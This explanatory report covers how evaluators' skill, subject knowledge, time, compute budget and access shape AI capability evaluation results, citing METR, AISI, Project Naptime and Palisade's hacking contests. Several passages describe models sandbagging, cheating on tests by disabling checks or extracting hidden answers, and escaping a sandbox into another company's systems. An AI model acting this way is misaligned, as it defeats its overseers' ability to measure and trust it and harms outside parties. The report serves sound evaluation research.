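# How evaluators' skill, subject knowledge and time affect what AI capability evaluations find

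## What is capability elicitation, and where do people enter it?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, such as answering virology exam questions, repairing faulty programs or breaking into practice networks, and scores the results. Developers and regulators use the scores to decide whether a model is safe to release, and businesses use them to see whether it can take over a task. Some evaluations focus on danger. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says these should measure how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a specified harm. It also warns that performance varies a great deal with prompts, tools, time and the user's expertise.

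That variation is the reason for elicitation, the work done after training to bring out the best performance a model can give on a task. A person who types one plain question into a chat window gets one attempt, which the model writes straight through without looking anything up or checking its answer. The model may have misread the question, or put a correct answer in a form that the scoring program rejects. Elicitors are the people who do elicitation, whether for the developer, for an outside evaluator or for themselves in a contest. If a result is too low because they did too little elicitation or did it badly, this is called under-elicitation.

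### What elicitation adds

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous capabilities. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, tools such as a command line or internet access, choosing the best of several candidate answers, and groups of model instances that criticise one another. Many of these need a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on examples of the task, changes the model itself. One developer's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), also counts it as elicitation.

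*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews published techniques for improving trained models and estimates how much extra training compute would have given the same improvement. Most techniques matched the gain from more than five times the training compute, and some matched the gain from more than twenty times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The paper reports no new experiments, and the techniques it covers date from 2023 or earlier.

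METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks in coding, system administration and question answering. With a simple scaffold, the raw version succeeded on 5% of them. The June 2023 release, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and use tools, reached 30% with the same scaffold. METR then added better tools, reworked prompts and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, but this gain was not statistically significant. Most of the total rise therefore came from OpenAI's further training. METR tentatively concluded that once a model has been competently fine-tuned, others can't easily make dramatic gains, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

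Two details of that study show how the scores depended on the evaluators. METR had spent only "a day or two" on prompts for the raw model, and thought that more work would probably have raised its 5% score. The same GPT-4 also did noticeably worse in two popular open-source scaffolds of the time than in METR's own basic one. Adding scaffolding can lower a score if evaluators don't notice that it is hindering the model.

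Elicitation need not aim for a model's best possible performance. The right level of elicitation depends on what the evaluator wants to know, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. A company choosing a model to answer customers' letters wants to know how it typically performs, but a model's best performance matters more when the question is whether it has a dangerous capability.

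### Four things that "effort" can mean

Reports often describe the human side of an evaluation with a single word such as "effort". AISI's protocol is more specific. It describes malicious actors as differing in their technical ability to apply elicitation techniques, their knowledge of the subject, and their computing resources. The first two are human variables, and two more should be considered alongside them.

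- Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject under test, such as virology or network security. It helps a person to pose the task well and to judge whether an answer is right.
- Elicitation skill is knowledge of how to get good work from a model through prompts, tools, settings and the diagnosis of failures. AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, with methods that often transfer poorly from one model or task to the next.
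- Working time is the hours or weeks that people spend reading what the model did, changing something and trying again before the run that counts.
- Help during the run is whatever a person contributes once the model has started: a hint, a choice among options, a correction, a step done by hand.

An invented example shows how subject knowledge and engineering skill contribute separately. Suppose a model has to plan the purification of a new dye, and an independent laboratory checks ten of its plans. A chemist asks for the plans in a chat window. She sees that the model keeps choosing a solvent that destroys the dye, rephrases her request, and gets two plans that work. A machine-learning engineer who knows no chemistry builds a scaffold with a solubility database and a step in which the model checks its own plan. He gets five working plans but doesn't notice that some database entries are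 in the wrong units. When the two work together, the chemist spots the unit errors, the engineer fixes the tool, and eight plans work.

All three invented scores come from the same model. The gap between two and five reflects elicitation skill, and the gap between five and eight reflects the domain expertise that the engineer lacked. With another two weeks, he might have found the bad units himself, so time can partly substitute for expertise. If the chemist had instead told the model, halfway through, to change the solvent, the score would also have risen, but some of the chemistry in the plan would have been hers.

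In real evaluations, skill, subject knowledge and time tend to go together. A well-funded team has engineers, specialists and months to spend, so when it gets higher scores from a model than a smaller team does, the scores alone do not show which of these caused the difference.

### Computing budget and access

Two other influences on a score are easily mistaken for human effort. One is the computing budget, usually counted in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. For *More compute, more capability*, AISI raised the budget while keeping its cybersecurity tasks the same. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when models had at least 10 million tokens for each. With 2.5 million tokens, the newest models could complete tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours, succeeding four times in five. With 50 million, they could complete tasks of about 14 hours at the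 same success rate. METR's 2024 agents, by contrast, did not improve with budgets above half a million tokens. A larger budget does not help everywhere. On a set of healthcare questions, every model levelled off within its usual allowance, and AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work.

Using a large token budget can take little skill. The experiments in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used the same simple setup for every model and benchmark: between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, automatic summaries of earlier work when the record grew too long for the model to read, and up to 999 chances to submit an answer. But someone still has to know that the summaries are necessary, because without them a long run exceeds what the model can read at once and much of the budget goes unused.

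The other influence is the access that the developer grants. An outside team may only be able to send prompts, or it may also be able to fine-tune the model, see its internal workings, or test a version that hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's own interface, which allowed one kind of training, and thought that full access might have produced substantially stronger results. The developer also limits an outside team's working time by deciding when its access begins and ends.

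### Three set-ups

In an autonomous run, an agent attempts a task with no human input after the start. This tests what the model does alone, but the elicitor still shapes its behaviour by choosing the prompt, the tools and when to stop. The dye plans from the engineer's scaffold came from autonomous runs in this sense.

In an assisted run, a person gives hints, picks among options, corrects errors or does some of the steps. This shows what the model can do with a given amount of help, and is often closer than an unassisted run to how a capable user would work with it. The result reflects the work of both the person and the model, and means little without a record of what each did.

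An uplift trial measures people's performance rather than the model's. Uplift is how much more people achieve with a model than similar people achieve without one, and researchers usually make the groups similar by assigning participants at random. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) does not count such studies as capability evaluations, because they treat the model's assistance as an intervention and measure its effect. For misuse, however, the question is how large that effect is.

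*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a trial include three conditions: people with ordinary resources such as web search, the model by itself, and people with the model. It labels performance in these conditions H, AI and HAI, respectively, and defines two ratios.

U = HAI / H  
S = HAI / max(H, AI)

U is uplift. S is what they call synergy, and it exceeds 1 only when people using the model do better than both the unaided people and the model alone. Suppose that chemists working without a model produce four good dye plans in ten, the model alone produces five, and chemists with the model produce six. Then U is 1.5 and S is 1.2. If the chemists with the model had produced only four and a half on average, U would still have been above 1, but S would have been 0.9, because the model did better alone.

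The ratios can mislead when unaided success rates are low. If unaided novices never succeed, H is zero and U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a wholly new capability. A rise from 1% to 5% also gives a larger U than a rise from 40% to 80%, so readers need the raw success rates as well as the ratio.

Red-teaming, in which people act as adversaries or misusers and look for dangerous behaviour or capability, often resembles an assisted run without a comparison group. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that red-team exercises tend to stop as soon as harmful content appears, and that their reports rarely include what the same people could have done with a search engine.

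### Why a low score is harder to read than a high one

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a model's success on a task as a lower bound on its capability: the model can do at least this much, though not always in other settings. They find no matching upper bound. A model may fail because it lacks the capability, because the elicitor did a poor job, or because it underperformed on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. No principled method exists to tell whether the elicitation was as good as it could be. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly holds that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

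In the invented dye task, a more skilled elicitor makes a failure much more informative and a pass only slightly more so. Suppose that before the test the model is as likely to have the ability as not, that an unskilled team brings out a real ability half the time, and that a model without the ability passes by accident 5% of the time. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95), or 34%. After a pass, it is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 91%. With a skilled team that brings out a real ability 90% of the time, the chance is 10% after a failure and 95% after a pass.

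A team's failure to elicit a dangerous capability is evidence of safety only if someone shows that the team was good at elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart argue in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that regulation should require developers to state and defend the assumption that elicitation was adequate. Academic papers often omit basic facts about how models were tested. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited published evaluations of language models and found that only 21% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on or off. Without that information, readers can't tell how much of a poor result is due to the model and how much to the way it was tested.

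The problem is somewhat easier for misuse, because the only capabilities that matter are those that people can bring out. If a team more skilled than any likely attacker failed to bring out a capability, that would be good evidence that attackers would fail too, even if the system had some hidden ability. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but think it extremely likely that current evaluations don't meet that standard. The reasoning also doesn't apply to a system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator had found.

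Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes a different limit on the evaluator. The paper represents the model and its evaluator by the distinctions each can draw. It proves that a model that can draw all of its evaluator's distinctions, as well as finer ones, can answer as though it could draw only the evaluator's. A pass then shows only that the model discriminates at least as finely as the person or program grading it. More elicitation effort does not raise this lower bound, but a more discerning evaluator can. The proof concerns an idealised agent with no memory between questions, and telling two things apart is only a precondition for doing a task well. Still, the result suggests that elicitation skill cannot replace domain expertise. The engineer in the dye example could improve the plans, but he could not have told a sound plan from one that was merely plausible.

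High scores can mislead too, and the one-in-twenty figure above would be higher if evaluators took fewer precautions. Leaked answers are the most familiar cause. A model that was trained on the test questions may score higher than it would on new ones. Elicitors can cause a similar error by adjusting prompts on the same questions they later report results for, so that extra working time inflates the score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to tune on one set of questions and report results from another.

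Cheating is a third cause. Models have searched for benchmark answers online, switched off the checks that their code was failing and found solution files left in the test environment. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a much more serious case, which CSIS recounts. Models being tested for hacking ability broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, they obtained information there that helped them cheat. Their score could not show how well they did the intended tasks, though the break-in was strong evidence of hacking ability.

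Excessive help is the exception that depends most directly on people. A specialist who keeps correcting a model can get it through a task it does not understand, often without meaning to, since even a question such as "are you sure about that solvent?" is a hint. The condition in which people work without the model guards against this by showing how much of the success they could have achieved on their own.

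## What does a skilled elicitor do that an unskilled one misses?

When an agent fails a task, an unskilled evaluator may only record the failure. A skilled one reads the transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and what its tools returned, to work out the cause. The agent may have lacked the ability, or it may have stopped to wait for approval that nobody was there to give. METR organised its 2024 guidelines for capability elicitation around the difference between these two kinds of failure.

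METR wanted a score that reflects what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without making the evaluator do all of that work. Someone who steals a model can fine-tune it, and users of a popular model will try many approaches. A developer might also adjust a model to fail a test's tasks while keeping the ability they measure. The evaluator therefore corrects the faults that are easy to fix and treats the rest as limits of the model.

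### METR's procedure

In the AXRP podcast episode *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), METR's Beth Barnes contrasted this kind of protocol with a benchmark, which is usually just a data set. The protocol needs a development set of tasks for evaluators to experiment on and a separate test set that they leave alone until they are ready to measure.

1. The team does basic elicitation. It fine-tunes the model to follow instructions and use tools, and gives it at least a command line, room to reason in writing and some way of handling long tasks. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, the team uses the best one.
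2. It runs the agent on the development set, reads the transcripts and identifies the most important causes of failure.
3. It sorts these failures into spurious, real and trade-off, fixes what it can, and runs the agent again. It stops when no spurious failures remain and it has either dealt with every major type of failure or fixed the five biggest and found new types appearing.
4. It runs the agent on the test set. Someone reads every run that fell short of the best score and writes down why. For a spurious failure, the team can repair the fault and rerun the task, patch the mistake and let the run continue (a form of human help), or count the run as a success. Real failures stand.
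5. It looks for warning signs. Failures on very easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the team tuned the agent too closely to the tasks it could see. If the total falls after researchers exclude or repeat runs, METR treats that as evidence that they are gaming the evaluation.

METR hoped a small team experienced in such evaluations could do all this within a month, and listed the labour required as a weakness.

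### Spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs

A spurious failure has little to do with ability but can change the score a lot, and a small fix removes it on nearly every task. Some are bugs, as when the agent's code cuts off the end of the instructions. Others are habits of the model, such as refusing on ethical grounds, claiming that it can't use the internet when it can, or doing part of the work and suggesting that someone else finish it. Missing general knowledge, such as today's date or how the tools work, also counts if the same few lines in every prompt would supply it.

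A real failure has no obvious fix. The model might reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept, lose track of its goal, or not know the subject. METR also counts a missing fact as a real failure if only one task requires it.

Trade-offs fall between spurious and real failures. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to check less would fix that run but could make it careless on the next task. Evaluators can correct trade-offs in the test set as if they were spurious, or try to fix them on the development set and accept whatever failures remain.

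METR offers three signs that a bad habit is spurious: attentive people with no domain expertise can spot and correct it, GPT-4 could learn to identify examples of it, and it recurs in the same direction. If an agent always assumes tasks are easier than they are, one sentence in the prompt may correct this. If it underestimates the difficulty of some tasks and overestimates that of others, its judgement is poor, and no single instruction will help. An elicitor has to compare many transcripts to tell which problem the agent has.

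### One set of runs, two readers

Suppose the dye-planning agent from the earlier example makes 20 runs on a test set. The scoring program passes 6 and fails 14, for a raw score of 30%. A novice and a skilled reader who knows both chemistry and agents each sort the failures, repair whatever they judge spurious, and rerun or rescore those runs.

| What happened | Runs | Novice's label | Skilled reader's label | Passes gained by novice | Passes gained by skilled reader |
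|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asked for approval and waited | 4 | Spurious | Spurious | 3 | 3 |
| The agent wrote "propan-2-one" where the answer key had "acetone" | 3 | Real | Spurious | 0 | 3 |
| The database tool cut off its reply, so the agent chose from a partial list | 2 | Real | Spurious | 0 | 2 |
| The agent rechecked its plan until the tokens ran out | 2 | Real | Trade-off | 0 | 0 |
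| The agent had all the data and chose a solvent that destroys the dye | 3 | Real | Real | 0 | 0 |

The novice looks at how each run ended. Four ended with the agent asking for approval, which is easy to recognise, so he tells the agent that nobody will reply and reruns those tasks. Three now pass, and he reports 9 out of 20, or 45%. The other ten failures all look to him like wrong or unfinished plans.

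The skilled reader reports 14 out of 20, or 70%. She knows that propan-2-one is another name for acetone, so she corrects the answer key. She opens the database replies and finds that two of them stop in the middle of a line. She leaves the two trade-offs as failures because when she told the agent to check less on the development set, it began submitting careless plans.

An engineer who knew no chemistry would have repaired the database tool but missed the solvent's other name, and would have reported 55%. A chemist who never looked at the tool replies would have reported 60%. Even two equally careful teams could report different scores. If the skilled reader had decided in advance to correct excessive checking in the test set as well, and both runs had then passed, her score would have been 80%. METR's rules allow either choice, so anyone interpreting the result needs to know which the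 team made.

Sorting failed runs can also inflate a score. If the novice had counted the three runs with the destructive solvent as successes because they "only needed a hint", he would have reported 60%. METR acknowledges both kinds of error. Its safeguard is an outside reviewer who reads the test transcripts and confirms that every failed run has an explanation and a defensible label.

### Where subject knowledge enters

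METR's rule that attentive non-experts can identify spurious habits is plausible for refusals, laziness and waiting for permission, which look much the same in chemistry as in accounting. The rule works less well for faults in the tasks themselves. METR counts all the bugs on its list as spurious, including incorrect automatic scoring and tasks in which the human testers relied on background information that the agent never received. A non-chemist would struggle to notice either fault in a chemistry task.

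Nearly right answers cause a similar difficulty. If a plan has eight steps and one wrong temperature, a specialist can tell whether the model slipped once or misunderstood the whole process, and therefore which fix is worth trying on the development set, while a generalist can tell only that the plan failed. Refusals can also be hard to recognise if the model leaves out the crucial step instead of declining openly. This looks like ignorance to someone who doesn't know what the step should have been.

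How evaluators should treat a missing fact depends on what the evaluation is for. METR designed its guidelines mainly for agents that work alone, where it makes sense to count a missing fact as a real failure because nobody will be there to supply it. When the concern is misuse by a knowledgeable person, the same rule can make the score too low. If an agent failed only because it didn't know that a dye breaks down above 40 degrees, a chemist could have told it so in one sentence. Only someone with a chemist's knowledge would recognise that the missing fact was the sole cause of the failure.

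Some tasks have no answer key. In METR's November 2026 capability update, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers judged them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report, the researchers found none of the designs useful. Someone who had never built an evaluation could not have judged the designs with any authority.

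### From informed guesses to current practice

METR had not used the guidelines in a full evaluation when it published them. It also had not tested whether the three classes of failure are natural groupings or whether they respond to fixes as it expected. It asked readers to treat its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

METR still follows the outline of the 2024 guidelines but has changed some details. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR now measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Staff first choose a scaffold and remove spurious failures on a small development set. They then run the agent six times on each task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in total, and check whether it had enough tokens. Software, keyword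 searches and staff flag possible cheating, and several people review the flagged runs. The 2024 guidelines had someone read every run that fell short of the best score, but reviewers now concentrate on the flagged ones. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

METR still looks for spurious failures in the test set. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, staff read many failed runs from an earlier version of the model. Some failures seemed genuine, but others came from broken tasks that had ambiguous instructions or required tools the agent lacked. Leaving out seven such tasks raised the estimated horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. This 28% gain is small compared with the original uncertainty range of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The same change raised the older GPT-5's score by about as much, so the comparison between the two models hardly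 changed.

The choice of scaffold may have mattered more. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold, METR estimated a horizon of less than an hour, though it could not use exactly the same tasks. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for a different style of work. A less careful evaluator might have assumed that the developer's own software would get the best performance from the model.

Experienced evaluators can also leave faults in their tasks for a long time. METR had been publishing results from its test suite since March 2025. For a new version, METR (2026) removed 15 of the 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on. It also moved to different evaluation software and compared five models on the old tasks in both systems. Two of the models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better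 in the old system.

METR calls its review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's failures highly biased, because staff who examine only failed runs will find only reasons to raise the score. Successes can be spurious too. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. The estimated horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. The way METR classified passing runs therefore changed this estimate far more than removing the seven faulty tasks had changed the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

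### Showing that a change helped

METR's guidelines are mostly about diagnosing failures. AISI's 2025 protocol focuses more on whether an apparent improvement is genuine. Researchers measure a baseline score without the new technique, decide what type of analysis they will use, and run a small pilot study. They also take care to keep the test questions out of the tuning.

An unskilled elicitor can easily mistake luck for improvement. METR found that results can vary widely even between runs with identical agents and prompts. If an engineer rewrites a prompt and the pass rate rises from 12 in 20 to 14 in 20, the new wording may have had no effect. Keeping the best of ten wordings makes a lucky result even more likely, which is another reason to report scores on fresh tasks.

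The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which draws on AISI's protocol, recommends dividing the tasks into three sets. Evaluators explore by hand on two to five tasks, tune on 70–80% of the tasks and keep the remaining 20–30% for the reported score. Beginners might not think to compare their early results from the exploratory set with the developer's published scores. Evaluators should do this and investigate any large gap, because companies that host a model sometimes run it in a degraded form.

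AISI's researchers report negative results as well as positive ones, so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. For prompts and scaffolds, the protocol's guidance is to find and fix glaring failures, make sure the agent uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help, such as asking the model to reason in steps. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of this work as evolving norms and has set up a working group to develop them. A newcomer can follow the rules about baselines and data from a checklist, but learning to judge which odd behaviour in a transcript is worth pursuing probably takes practice alongside experienced colleagues. AISI's account gives no figures for how much the protocol changes scores.

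### Declaring that the work is done

At the end of METR's 2024 procedure, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and so don't expect another team to do significantly better on the test set. They also declare that any safety margin they used is large enough to cover possible gains from further elicitation, larger models and the passage of time.

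For the first claim, evaluators vouch only that no known approach would predictably produce a large gain within a week. METR accepts that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that produces such a gain, and evaluators don't have to rule that out. An outside team also depends on the developer for knowledge of known approaches. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically, but METR did not verify this independently.

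METR prefers to check a score by having a second team try to beat it. For a fair comparison, the second team would need at least as much skill as the first and the same model, access and token budget, and it would have to tune without seeing the test tasks. It would also need enough runs to tell a real improvement from chance. A 70% score from 20 independent runs has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so a second team that scored 80% on another 20 might just have been lucky.

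Another check uses a model whose abilities the testers already know. Researchers train a "password-locked" model to perform badly unless its prompt contains a secret password. The elicitors then run their full procedure without the password, and their score shows how much of the hidden ability they recovered. METR suggested this test but did not require it. A deliberately trained lock may be easier or harder to undo than the habits a model picks up in ordinary training, so elicitors who undo the lock may still fail to overcome those habits.

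## How much more have other teams drawn from the same models?

METR prefers to check a score by having a second team try to beat it. In 2024 two outside teams did roughly that with published hacking benchmarks, and both reported far higher scores than the original evaluators. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, cite the two cases as evidence that evaluations have underestimated what models can do. The primary papers support that conclusion but also show that some of the gain had other causes, such as extra attempts and repairs to the scoring.

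### Project Naptime

Meta released a set of security tests called CyberSecEval 2 in April 2024. In some of them, the model reads the source code of a small program with a planted flaw and must write an input that exploits it. Models did badly, and *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) concluded that models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability-research team Project Zero, thought Meta had made the tests unrealistically difficult. The model had to reply with only an answer in a fixed format, so it couldn't reason in writing, and it couldn't test and revise its ideas. They based their own framework, Project Naptime, on their experience of how human researchers find flaws. It gave the model a researcher's tools, up to 16 steps per attempt and several independent attempts, and it checked each result automatically. They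 reported that scores, out of a maximum of 1.00, rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on tests of buffer overflows, a common memory flaw, and from 0.24 to 0.76 on tests of "advanced memory corruption".

On the buffer-overflow tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 in Meta's study and 0.02 when Glazunov and Brand repeated Meta's prompt. In Naptime, it scored 0.71 with one attempt per test and 1.00 with ten. With ten attempts using Meta's prompt, it scored only 0.12, so retries alone explain little of the improvement.

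The memory-corruption comparison is weaker. The 0.24 came from neither of the original models that Glazunov and Brand retested, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's study. Glazunov and Brand also changed how the tests detected a crash, and later found that some programs had an easy solution that Meta hadn't intended. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's scores before and after they removed that solution.

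| Set-up | Original programs, 1 attempt | Original programs, 20 attempts | Corrected programs, 1 attempt | Corrected programs, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt | 0.16 | – | 0.12 | – |
| Meta's prompt with more consistent crash detection | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Project Naptime | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

With a single attempt, better crash detection doubled the score on the original programs, and all of Naptime's tools added only another 0.04. Naptime made a large difference only when the model had many attempts. The fairest comparison is on the corrected programs with 20 attempts each, where the score rose from 0.32 to 0.55, a substantial gain but much smaller than the difference between the two published figures.

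Naptime did not help every model. GPT-3.5 Turbo's buffer-overflow score with 20 attempts went from 0.19 to 0.21. Glazunov and Brand suggest that smaller models struggle to chain together so many tools. Some models also scored lower because they were missing an instruction. When the researchers added one sentence telling the model to find and exploit a flaw, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

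Meta's prompt had also made the models look about equally incapable. With one attempt, all four models that Glazunov and Brand tested scored between 0.00 and 0.02 on buffer overflows. In Naptime, with ten attempts, their scores ranged from 0.12 to 1.00.

### InterCode-CTF

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 challenges taken from a hacking practice site for high-school students. Petrov and Volkov work at Palisade Research, which studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems. They write that the benchmark's creators reported a success rate of up to 40% with GPT-4o, and that Palisade reached 92% after five weeks of elicitation. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), Palisade's original account, instead attributes the 40% to GPT-4, an older model.

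The correction makes little difference to the conclusion, because Turtayev and colleagues also ran GPT-4o in an agent that followed the original design. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 there, solving 26 of 85 challenges at the first attempt and 43 with ten attempts at each. Palisade's improved agent, using only GPT-4o, solved 79 with up to five attempts, so the same model went from about half the challenges to more than nine-tenths with fewer attempts. The headline result of 81 challenges (95%) came from an agent that also used a stronger model, o1-preview, for planning.

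Palisade left out 15 of the original 100 challenges. Twelve needed internet resources that no longer existed, two required the model to see images, and one had an answer that no longer matched. Even if all 15 counted as failures, the GPT-4o agent would have solved 79 challenges, more than the 72 that another team solved on the full set with purpose-built interactive tools.

Most of the improvements came from reading logs and fixing obvious faults. The original design allowed the agent ten actions per challenge, showed it only the first 500 characters of each result and kept only its last five exchanges. Agents often found the secret string but ran out of actions before submitting it. Palisade relaxed these limits, installed programs the model kept trying to use, and had the model reason before each action. METR would probably classify many of the original failures as spurious.

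No single change accounts for the result. Turtayev and colleagues removed the 95% agent's improvements one at a time, and each time it solved two to eight fewer challenges. It solved ten fewer when the smaller GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-4o for everything except planning. That version still solved 71, compared with 49 for o1-preview in the original design, though o1-preview had only one attempt at each challenge.

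Some answers may have come from memory. The agent occasionally produced the answer to a different challenge, so Turtayev and colleagues asked it to submit answers without doing the work. It got nine right, seven of them within a turn or two, though that may only mean those challenges were simple. The researchers suspect that the training data contained part of the benchmark, but they still think the improvement is real. Memorised answers could have raised the baseline as well as the final score, but more turns and a better way of submitting answers would also give a model more chances to use them.

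### Palisade's open contests

In March 2025 Petrov and Volkov tried another way to find out what evaluators had missed, inviting outside teams to enter AI agents in two capture-the-flag contests alongside human competitors. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, supplied the challenges.

The first contest, AI vs. Humans, lasted 48 hours and had a prize fund of $7,500. Its 20 challenges covered cryptography and reverse engineering, and agents could do all of them on their own machines. Palisade aimed for a difficulty at which its existing agent, React&Plan, would solve about half. Of the 403 registered teams, 158 solved at least one challenge. Six of those 158 were AI teams, which ran seven agents between them. The second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, began a week later and had 8,129 registered teams. Its 62 challenges were more varied. Two of the AI teams took part.

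| Agent | Who entered it | Development work reported | First contest (of 20) | Second contest (of 62) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Alias Robotics, a security company | About 500 hours | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Code | Palisade | Off-the-shelf coding agent with a contest prompt | 19 | 5 |
| FCT | A team from a leading AI developer | Not stated | 19 | Did not enter |
| imperturbable | One person | 17 hours | 19 | Did not enter |
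| Cyagent | Researchers | Not stated | 18 | Did not enter |
| Project S1ngularity | An individual entrant | Not stated | 14 | Did not enter |
| React&Plan | Palisade | Agent from the InterCode-CTF study | 14 | 2 |
| Aider | Palisade | Not stated | Did not enter | 3 |

In the first contest, a team with 500 hours of development time, a person with 17 and an off-the-shelf product all solved 19 of the 20 challenges. This tie is weak evidence that development time hardly matters, because the three agents could still differ in ability. One might only just manage the second-hardest challenge while another could solve considerably harder ones, and both would score 19 if the hardest challenge, which no agent solved along with the other 19, was beyond them. React&Plan's lower score is more informative, since it shows that React&Plan fell short of what other agents could do.

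The organisers ranked tied teams by speed, which separated the four agents on 19 but is a different measure from score. CAI's developers, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), report in *CAI* that their agent got its last answer 30 minutes before the next AI team.

The hours are also hard to compare. The person who reported 17 hours started from other people's work, adapting Claude Code and EnIGMA, the agent that had earlier scored 72 on InterCode-CTF. Most of this person's prompt changes were meant to stop the model from guessing answers, make it inspect a challenge before choosing a strategy, or point it towards tools that were easier for it to use. CAI's 500 hours went into a general framework for security testing, much of which a contest in cryptography and reverse engineering would not have needed.

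In the second contest, CAI and Palisade's Claude Code agent were no longer tied, and neither came close to solving every challenge. CAI solved 20 and Claude Code solved 5. Petrov and Volkov explain that Palisade's scaffold was not built to interact with remote machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. That is a clear case of under-elicitation, but it may not explain the whole gap, because Claude Code solved at most a quarter of the roughly 20 challenges that did not need a remote machine.

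CAI's result in the second contest is probably also too low. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues stopped their agents after about three hours in both contests, although the second ran for several days. CAI was in 22nd place when they stopped it and finished 859th. They had also upgraded CAI's design since the first contest. So neither team's score shows the most its model could have achieved.

The two papers disagree about how much people helped. Petrov and Volkov describe the agents in the first contest as fully autonomous. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that CAI competed in a "mostly autonomous setup", with minimal human supervision. Their software lets an operator interrupt the agent at any time to guide it, and they report that this improves its success rate. They don't record how often anyone intervened in the contest, or on which challenges, so readers can't tell which attempts, if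 any, succeeded with an operator's help.

### What a difference in scores can show

All of these comparisons mix several influences. A simple way to keep track of them is to write a score as a sum:

score = model + elicitor + scaffold + chance

The elicitor term covers the team's domain expertise, elicitation skill and working time, and any help it gives the model during the run. Access, computing budget and the choice of tasks also affect the score, so we assume for now that these are the same for every team.

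Suppose that Team A tests model X and scores 62, while Team B tests model Y and scores 48. The difference is

62 − 48 = (X − Y) + (A − B) + difference in scaffold + difference in chance

If the scaffolds are identical and luck plays no part, the 14-point gap could mean that X is 14 points better and the teams are equally good, that the models are equal and Team A is 14 points better, or that X is 24 points better and Team A is 10 points worse. The scores fit all three explanations equally well. Running more tasks or repeating each run would reduce the role of chance, but every result for X would still come from Team A and every result for Y from Team B. When a different team tests each model, the effects of model and team are confounded, meaning that no analysis of the scores can separate them.

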